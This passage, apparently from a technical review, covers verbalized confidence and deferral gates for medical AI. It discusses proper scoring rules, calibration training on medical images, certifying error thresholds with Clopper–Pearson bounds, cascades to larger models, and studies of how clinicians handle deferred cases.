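| JEV | 88.3% | 0.901 | 68.9% | 1.7% | $0.026 |
| Decider V1.1 27B | 87.8% | 0.901 | 75.6% | 3.0% | $0.007 |
| Clef Flash | 73.7% | 0.766 | 38.2% | 9.7% | $0.016 |
| Solar Decide Flash | 72.9% | 0.791 | 59.1% | 12.8% | $0.030 |
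| Kev 4B | 67.7% | 0.784 | 15.6% | 3.0% | $0.012 |

Kev 4B was the least accurate of the 13 models, but few of its accepted answers were wrong because it rarely gave a probability as high as 0.90. Solar Decide Flash had almost the same AUROC, but nearly four times as many of its answers were accepted, with four times the error rate. Results at a fixed threshold therefore depend on how high each model's probabilities tend to be, as well as on how well the model detects errors.

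The probabilities are informative. In all 13 models, they gave a better Brier score than a constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy would have. In the gastroenterology study by Naderi and colleagues, the stated confidence of o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did not beat that baseline.

They may not carry much more information than ordinary token probabilities, though. JEV's gate caught 134 of its 149 errors (90%) by deferring 31% of the questions. In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o's token probability caught 87% of the errors by deferring 28%. The comparison is slightly biased toward GPT-4o, because Bentegeac and colleagues chose its threshold after seeing the answers.

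JEV's clearer advantages are speed and price. It took a median of 0.33 seconds per question, compared with 2.5 seconds for GPT-6.1 Sol, and GPT-6.1 Sol cost about 33 times as much. Their error rates are harder to compare. GPT-6.1 Sol got only 3.1% of all the questions wrong without any gate, while JEV's 1.7% error rate applies only to the questions it was surest about, which are probably easier for GPT-6.1 Sol too.

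GPT-6 Luna, which exists in both forms, answered 89.1% of the questions correctly as a decision model and 94.2% when it wrote its answers with low reasoning effort. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the two versions share the same weights. Decision models also need a list of options that includes the right answer, which an exam provides but a physician with an undiagnosed patient often cannot.

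### Why squared error rewards an honest number

Instead of replacing the stated number, a developer can train the model to improve it. The usual approach is to penalize the model by the squared difference between its confidence and the outcome, which is the Brier score for one answer. Suppose an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model states confidence $c$. The expected penalty is

$$E[(z-c)^2]=p(1-c)^2+(1-p)c^2=(c-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

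The last term does not depend on $c$, and the first is smallest when $c=p$, so the model minimizes its expected penalty by stating the true probability. If $p$ is 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7 and about 0.27 for stating 0.95.

Penalties that reward stating the true probability are called proper scoring rules. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not one of them. Its expected value is $p+c(1-2p)$, which falls as $c$ rises whenever $p$ is above one half, so the model would do best by claiming 100% in all those cases.

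Senoglu and colleagues describe several methods that build on such rules. ConfTuner works with the probabilities a model gives to each number it could write as its confidence. If the scale runs from 0 to $N$ and the model would write $v$ with probability $P(v)$, the penalty is

$$\sum_{v=0}^{N}P(v)\left(z-\frac vN\right)^2$$

Ordinary text training would penalize every wrong number equally. If the best number is 2, this penalty is smaller for writing 3 than for writing 7.

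Reinforcement-learning methods let the model write its confidence $c$ as a number, then reward it with a scoring rule. ReCalibrate uses the Brier score, while Rewarding Doubt and LoVeC use a logarithmic score, whose penalty is $-\ln c$ for a right answer and $-\ln(1-c)$ for a wrong one. Both scores are proper, but the logarithmic score penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong answer much more. A wrong answer at 99% confidence has a Brier penalty of 0.98 and a logarithmic penalty of 4.6, while at 90% the penalties are 0.81 and 2.3.

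These rules reward the best confidence estimate the model can give with the information it has. If the model can't detect any difference between its right and wrong answers, its best estimate is its overall accuracy every time, which doesn't help a gate choose which answers to defer. Training with these rules therefore improves a gate only if the model has, or can learn, some sign of which answers are wrong.

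### Training with and without the image

Senoglu and colleagues tried to supply such a sign for medical images by showing the model what happens when evidence is removed. They took 4,000 training questions from OmniMedVQA, a set of questions about many kinds of medical image, and made four versions of each. Each version paired the original image or a plain black one with the original answer options or a shuffled set containing new wrong options. The model answered each version ten times, giving 160,000 answers in all. They used the share of right answers to version $j$, written $\hat a_j$, to estimate the true probability of a correct answer.

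The training penalty has four parts:

- The Brier term is the squared difference between the confidence and $\hat a_j$, averaged over the numbers the model might write.
- The anchor term is the squared difference between the confidence and 0.5. It keeps the model from drifting to the ends of the scale.
- The alignment term compares two versions $j$ and $k$ that differ only in the image or only in the options. With $\hat c_j$ as the model's average confidence in version $j$, it is $[(\hat c_j-\hat c_k)-(\hat a_j-\hat a_k)]^2$, so confidence should fall as much as accuracy does when the evidence disappears.
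- The KL term, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, penalizes changes in how the model writes its reasoning and answer.

The total is

$$L=\lambda L_{\text{Brier}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{anchor}}+\alpha L_{\text{align}}+\beta L_{\text{KL}}$$

For MedGemma-4B, the researchers used $\lambda=0.2$, $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, so the anchor has four times the weight of the Brier term. This gives up the guarantee of the scoring rule. On their own, the first two terms are smallest at a confidence of

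$$c=0.2\,\hat a_j+0.8\times0.5=0.4+0.2\,\hat a_j$$

An answer that is always right would then get 0.6, and one that is always wrong 0.4.

The alignment term widens this range when the image matters. Suppose the model is always right with the image and right a quarter of the time without it, and the change of options makes no difference. The best confidence is then about 0.84 with the image and 0.21 without it. If the model is always right even with a black image, the alignment term has no effect and the best confidence stays at 0.6. The penalty thus favors high confidence for answers that depend on the image, even over equally reliable answers that do not. (This calculation leaves out the KL term, which concerns the answers.)

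### Better calibration without better discrimination

The researchers tested the trained model on new OmniMedVQA questions and on two datasets it had not been trained on, PMC-VQA and the image questions in MedXpertQA. The arrows show the change from the original MedGemma-4B. The last column gives the Brier score for always reporting a confidence equal to the trained model's accuracy.

| Test set | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Constant |
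|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA | 70.5% → 80.5% | 0.628 → 0.926 | 0.146 → 0.184 | 0.219 → 0.111 | 0.157 |
| PMC-VQA | 45.5% → 46.3% | 0.533 → 0.640 | 0.445 → 0.097 | 0.445 → 0.243 | 0.249 |
| MedXpertQA | 23.8% → 23.4% | 0.486 → 0.514 | 0.656 → 0.184 | 0.617 → 0.257 | 0.179 |

MedXpertQA is the clearest example of training that improves calibration but not discrimination. ECE fell by almost three quarters, while AUROC stayed within one standard error of chance. Training lowered the model's confidence on hard questions in general, but that confidence still did not separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration also remained far from complete. Stating 50% for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.25, slightly better than the trained model's 0.257, and stating 23.4%, the model's accuracy, would have given 0.179.

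On OmniMedVQA, by contrast, discrimination improved greatly but ECE got worse. Confidence averaged 0.723 for right answers and 0.317 for wrong ones, or about 0.64 overall, well below the accuracy of 80.5%. The trained model was therefore underconfident, as expected given the strong pull towards 0.5. A hospital could correct this by rescaling its confidence scores, without losing any discrimination.

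The AUROC of 0.926 warrants some caution because accuracy on that collection also rose by ten points. The AUROCs before and after training therefore describe different sets of answers, and the increase does not come only from better judgment of the same answers. Much of the increase also seems specific to the collection. When the researchers trained MedGemma on PMC-VQA instead, its AUROC on OmniMedVQA rose only from 0.628 to 0.728.

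Removing the penalty's alignment term lowered AUROC on OmniMedVQA to 0.736. Removing its KL term raised AUROC on PMC-VQA from 0.640 to 0.704 but lowered accuracy from 46.3% to 31.3%, so selecting a model by AUROC alone would have favored the less accurate version.

ConfTuner, which the researchers adapted to images, was much weaker for MedGemma, with an AUROC of 0.708 on OmniMedVQA. But for a second model, Qwen2-VL-7B, its AUROC was 0.860, against 0.884 for the full method, and its ECE was half that of the full method. The more elaborate penalty may therefore not be worth using for every model. Neither method did better than chance on MedXpertQA with either model.

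Better calibration can still change how many answers a gate accepts at a fixed threshold. Senoglu and colleagues set the threshold at 6 on the model's scale of 1 to 10. On OmniMedVQA, the trained MedGemma gave 71 right and 3 wrong recommendations per 100 cases and deferred the rest. On MedXpertQA, wrong recommendations fell from 76 to 25 per 100 cases. But because the AUROC was so close to chance, right recommendations probably fell in about the same proportion, from roughly 24 to 8. The gate let through fewer errors because it accepted fewer answers, and about three in four accepted answers were still wrong.

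## Choosing a threshold and handing over the deferred cases

Bentegeac et al. and Sabbaghziarani et al. chose their thresholds after seeing which answers were wrong. A hospital cannot do this because it has to set its threshold before the next patient arrives.

### Why the best threshold looks too good

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are wrong above any threshold, so no threshold can meet a 5% limit on errors. A strict threshold that accepts 20 answers has a 39% chance of accepting at most one wrong answer, which looks like an error rate of 5% or less. A looser threshold that accepts 100 answers has a 6% chance of accepting five or fewer wrong answers. Someone who tries many thresholds and keeps the best one gets several such chances, and often ends up with a strict threshold that accepted few answers and, by chance, few errors.

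A held-out set, made up of marked cases that played no part in choosing the threshold, removes this advantage. The error rate on it is right on average, but it can still be too low by chance. A cautious designer therefore uses an upper confidence bound, the highest error rate that the held-out results do not rule out. If the gate accepts $n$ held-out cases and $k$ of them are wrong, the 95% Clopper–Pearson bound is the rate $r$ at which $k$ or fewer errors would have a probability of exactly 5%:

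$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}r^i(1-r)^{n-i}=0.05$$

The threshold is certified for a 5% error limit if $r$ is at most 5%. Under this rule, a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit would be certified by chance at most one time in 20.

### How many accepted cases a certificate takes

If none of the $n$ accepted cases is wrong, the left side of the formula is $(1-r)^n$. A gate with a true error rate of 5% would accept 58 cases in a row without an error with probability $0.95^{58}\approx0.051$, and 59 with probability $0.95^{59}\approx0.048$. So for a threshold fixed in advance, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 5% takes 59 accepted cases with no errors. Deferred cases do not count toward the 59, so a gate that accepts a fifth of all cases needs about 295 marked cases in total.

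One error among the 59 cases raises the bound to 7.8%. The table shows how many accepted cases the certificate requires when there are errors, and how often a good gate, with a true error rate of 2%, would pass.

| Errors allowed | Accepted cases needed | Chance that a gate with 2% errors passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

The smallest test would therefore reject a good gate seven times out of ten. The designer also has to choose the number of cases beforehand, because adding cases until the gate passes is a form of repeated testing.

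Testing several thresholds on the same cases requires a correction. The simplest is to divide the 5% by the number of thresholds. With ten thresholds, each has to meet a 0.5% standard, which raises the number of accepted cases needed without an error from 59 to 104. Coarse confidence scores have an advantage here because they give fewer thresholds to test. The eight values that Qwen3-32B used for film reviews would require 99 cases, while the 630 values produced by weighting its digits would require 185. The roughly 170 cases in the tests by Khanmohammadi and colleagues are about what this formula requires for 300 thresholds. A designer can avoid the correction by choosing the threshold on one part of the marked cases and certifying only that threshold on the rest.

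### Certificates for eleven small models

In August 2026, Shen applied this bound, with the correction for several thresholds, to the eleven small models described earlier (0.5 to 14 billion parameters). The models answered school science questions and questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark whose wrong options reflect common misconceptions. Neither set is medical. For each of the 22 combinations of model and question set, Shen used 200 questions to rescale the confidence and choose a threshold, then tested both on 1,271 science questions or 617 from TruthfulQA.

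The paper proves that rescaling leaves the available gates unchanged. It also proves that, of all the thresholds that meet an error limit, the lowest accepts the most answers, even if the error rate rises and falls as the threshold changes. If no threshold meets the limit, the gate should defer everything. The paper also states the certificate as a proposition.

Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides the log-odds of every confidence score by the same constant, so it can never move a score from above 50% to below it. If a model always states more than 50% confidence but is right only 22.4% of the time, temperature scaling cannot reduce its expected calibration error (ECE) below 0.276. Qwen2.5-0.5B had that accuracy on TruthfulQA, and temperature scaling left its ECE at 0.283. Platt scaling can also add a constant to the log-odds, which lets scores cross 50%, and it reduced the ECE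 to 0.060.

With an error limit of 20%, only three of the 22 combinations received a certified threshold.

| Model and questions | Wrong without a gate | Coverage | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, science | 8.2% | 99.8% | 8.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, science | 12.1% | 93.3% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, TruthfulQA | 21.5% | 43.6% | 14.2% |

On the science questions, both models were well below the limit without deferring any answers, so their confidence contributed very little. TruthfulQA was the only benchmark where deferral brought a model from above the limit to below it, and this required deferring more than half of the answers.

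No combination received a certificate at a limit of 10%, partly because 200 questions are too few. Even if the gate accepts all 200 and the designer tests only one threshold, the bound allows at most 12 errors, or 6%, so Qwen2.5-14B, with an error rate of about 8%, would usually fail. Gemma3-12B did not get a certificate on the science questions even at a limit of 20%, although it got only 10.8% of the test questions wrong. A gate can therefore fail to get a certificate because there is too little evidence, even when its true error rate is below the limit.

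### New patients and hidden groups

A certificate holds only if new cases come from the same population as the marked ones. Shen tested what happens when they don't by applying thresholds chosen on the science questions to TruthfulQA. All five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. For Llama3.1-8B, the threshold accepted 95.9% of answers, and about half of those were wrong.

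Fitting a new temperature for TruthfulQA brought Gemma3-12B's error rate close to the limit, at 20.9%, but reduced its coverage from 99.4% to 34.8%. It did not help Llama3.1-8B, whose confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. In the brain-scan models, the link between confidence and correctness changed sign between patients and healthy volunteers, so patients can differ at least as much as these question sets do. A hospital therefore needs a new set of marked cases whenever the patients, the model or the prompt changes.

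A certificate can also hold for all accepted cases together while one group of them has many errors. In *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?*, Lazem and Teahan (2026) compressed eleven language models to save memory. Each compressed model decided whether to accept or reject information extracted from patient case reports, and passed low-margin decisions to its full version. The 2,500 decisions came from 2,484 patients, and no patient was in both the calibration and test sets.

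With a 5% limit on disagreement between the two versions, the overall rate on the test set never exceeded 3.9%, but it was 17.4% among OpenBioLLM-70B's "reject" decisions. Setting separate thresholds for "accept" and "reject" solved this. However, three models then had to defer every "reject" decision, two because they had made too few to certify and the third because it had too many disagreements. These certificates cover only agreement with the full model, which may itself be wrong. The deferral signal was also the decision margin, not verbalized confidence.

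### What clinicians do with a deferred case

Calculations of a deferral gate's benefit usually assume that clinicians handle a deferred case as they would without a model. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians read cases based on 45 hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, which can result from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease or any combination of the three. For each disease, they decided whether the patient had it and whether to treat it.

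Each clinician began with three cases without a model, then had six with one. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the model's predictions. For the other 134, a message that "the model defers to you" replaced 28 of the 135 predictions. Nearly all of those 28 predictions were wrong, and the table covers the clinicians' decisions about them.

| | No model | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
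|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnostic decisions | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnoses missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatment back to its original level. But clinicians missed 42% of the needed treatments, significantly more than the 31% they missed without a model.

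The case for harm depends on the treatment decisions, because the evidence on diagnoses is weaker. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Overall diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered main outcome, was almost the same as without a model.

When the model gave no prediction, clinicians may have taken this as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had to confirm beforehand that they understood it was not. The rate of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had. The researchers did not test this difference for significance, and the clinicians who had used such a tool were also older and included more physicians.

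The clinicians always did the cases without a model first, so practice or tiredness could have contributed to the results. They also worked through the cases in an online survey, not while caring for real patients. The model was a conventional classifier of X-rays and health records, not a language model, and the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A system that relied on stated confidence instead would withhold many correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

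The model still helped on balance. For the 107 predictions that everyone in the model phase saw, which were mostly right, treatment accuracy rose from 76% without a model to 83% in the group with withholding and 81% in the group without it. If all 135 predictions count equally, treatment accuracy rose by about 4 points with withholding and 1.5 points without it.

### When deferral improves accuracy

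Whether deferral helps depends on how accurate the recipient is on exactly the cases deferred. If the gate defers a share $d$ of all cases, the model would have been right on a share $m_D$ of them, and the recipient is right on a share $r_D$, then overall accuracy changes by

$$d\,(r_D-m_D)$$

The gate deferred 384 of GPT-4o's 1,000 MedQA answers, and 303 of those 384 were right, so $m_D$ is 79%. A clinician who answered 90% of the deferred questions correctly would raise overall accuracy from 89.0% to 93.3%, while one who answered 75% correctly would lower it to 87.5%.

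The way clinicians react to an abstention can decide the matter. Suppose a clinician would normally answer 83% of the deferred questions correctly, which would raise overall accuracy to 90.6%. If knowing about the deferral reduced that by 7 points, the same drop as in treatment accuracy in the study by Jabbour and colleagues, overall accuracy would be 87.9%, lower than with no deferral at all. (That drop was not statistically significant.)

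The comparison of models on cancer care showed that a recipient's overall accuracy is a poor guide to $r_D$. A hospital should therefore measure $r_D$ by having the intended recipients work through a sample of deferred cases under the conditions they will face in practice. It should also measure $r_D$ when the recipient is a search tool, because retrieval can turn right answers into wrong ones.

### Passing questions to a larger model

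*Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (Fanconi and van der Schaar, 2025) tests a cascade in which a Llama model with 1 billion parameters answers first. If confidence in that answer is low, a model with 8 billion parameters answers instead, and a human takes the cases that remain uncertain. Either model can judge the small model's answer, by stating its confidence as a number or by the probability it gives to "yes" when asked whether the answer is correct. Having the large model judge an answer takes less computation than having it write a new one.

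The researchers evaluated the first step by calculating how much accuracy the cascade gained per unit of compute, compared with always using the large model. Sending randomly chosen questions to the large model would score roughly 0, before counting the compute used for judging. The figures are percentages with standard errors.

| Judge and signal | School science, easy | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
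| Small model, stated confidence | −8.8 ± 16.4 | −8.0 ± 9.5 | −9.9 ± 8.9 |
| Small model, probability of "yes" | −4.4 ± 16.7 | −13.6 ± 9.3 | −4.8 ± 9.3 |
| Large model, stated confidence | 38.6 ± 14.5 | −4.1 ± 9.9 | 0.0 ± 9.1 |
| Large model, probability of "yes" | 118.3 ± 15.8 | 5.6 ± 9.7 | −3.7 ± 9.2 |

On easy science questions, the large model's judgment more than doubled the gain per unit of cost. On the medical questions, none of the signals did clearly better than random selection. Stronger models might do better, since even the larger of these two was small. The test also sent each question on with a probability that depended on confidence, which makes the signal noisier than a fixed threshold would.

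The researchers also let the system adjust its thresholds during use. In a simulation of 1,000 MedMCQA questions, the cascade had a lower combined penalty for errors, computing and abstentions than either model alone, but on MedQA the advantage was unclear. The system received the correct answer only when it passed a question to the human, so it got no feedback on the errors it accepted. A hospital using this method would need to check a random sample of accepted answers to find confident errors. Fanconi and van der Schaar also counted no errors for the human, which amounts to setting $r_D$ to 100%.

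### Learning when to defer

*L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) replaces the single confidence threshold with a small trained model. A text classifier answers first, and a logistic regression uses 18 features to estimate the chance that the answer is wrong. The features include the spread of the classifier's probabilities, the length of the text and phrases such as "caused by". If the estimate is high enough, the language model GPT-5-nano answers instead.

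One task was to recognize sentences that report a harmful effect of a drug. On 500 sentences, the classifier BioBERT was right on 94.8% and GPT-5-nano on 83.4%. Deferring 7% of the sentences to GPT-5-nano still raised accuracy to 95.8%, because GPT-5-nano was right on 89% of the deferred sentences, while BioBERT would have been right on about 75% of them by the formula above. Deferring a random 7% lowered accuracy to 93.8%.

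The learned rule reached 95.8% accuracy. An ordinary threshold on BioBERT's own probability reached 95.4% while deferring 2.2% of the sentences, so the learned rule gained only two sentences out of 500. The paper's error counts are also inconsistent. It analyses 36 remaining errors, but an accuracy of 95.8% leaves only 21.

The second task was to classify treatment outcomes in hospital discharge summaries. GPT-5-nano was more accurate than ClinicalBERT (96.8% against 94.6%), and deferring 16.8% of the 279 cases gave a combined accuracy of 98.6%. However, the test included only cases on which two other language models agreed and used their shared label as the correct answer, which may have favored GPT-5-nano.

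The logistic regression learns where the first classifier goes wrong but not where GPT-5-nano is right, so it treats a case that both models get wrong as just as suitable for deferral as one that GPT-5-nano would correct. Kondadadi and Ortega chose the threshold that gave the best combined result, which accounts for GPT-5-nano's accuracy on average but not case by case.

### Deferring with an explanation

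A deferral can also come with advice. *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) presents a system that uses reports of lower-spine MRI scans to classify each of three kinds of narrowing as present or absent at each of six levels. The language model writes a probability that the narrowing is present, with one reason for and one against. A probe of the model's activations estimates the same probability, and the system can use either estimate or their average.

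A stated probability of 0.05 here means a confident "no", so the system calculates confidence from the distance to one half:

$$\text{confidence}=2\,|p-0.5|$$

The researchers measured deferral by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. For the original 13-billion-parameter model, the area was 0.897 with the verbalized probability, 0.995 with the activations and 0.993 with the average of the two. About 95% of the correct answers were "no", so a program that always answered "no" and deferred at random would score about 0.95, better than the verbalized probability. Training the model on filtered answers from a larger one raised the verbalized score to 0.988, while the activations and the average both reached about 0.997. Averaging did not improve on the activations for choosing which cases to defer, but it made the classifications slightly more accurate.

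In a pilot study, 20 people with biomedical backgrounds, none of them spine specialists, judged the 30 least certain of 540 test cases. They answered each case first, and if they disagreed with the model, they saw its reasons and could change their answer. Every participant became more accurate with this guidance, and their average accuracy was higher than the model's alone. Whether they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right, so they did not simply follow it.

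The pilot does not show that the reasons made the difference, because every participant who learned that the model disagreed also saw its reasons. But its results contrast with those of Jabbour and colleagues, whose clinicians became less accurate when they saw wrong predictions. Having to commit to an answer before seeing the model's may have protected the pilot's participants. Testing that would require randomly assigning clinicians to see the model's advice before or after they give their own answer to the same deferred cases.
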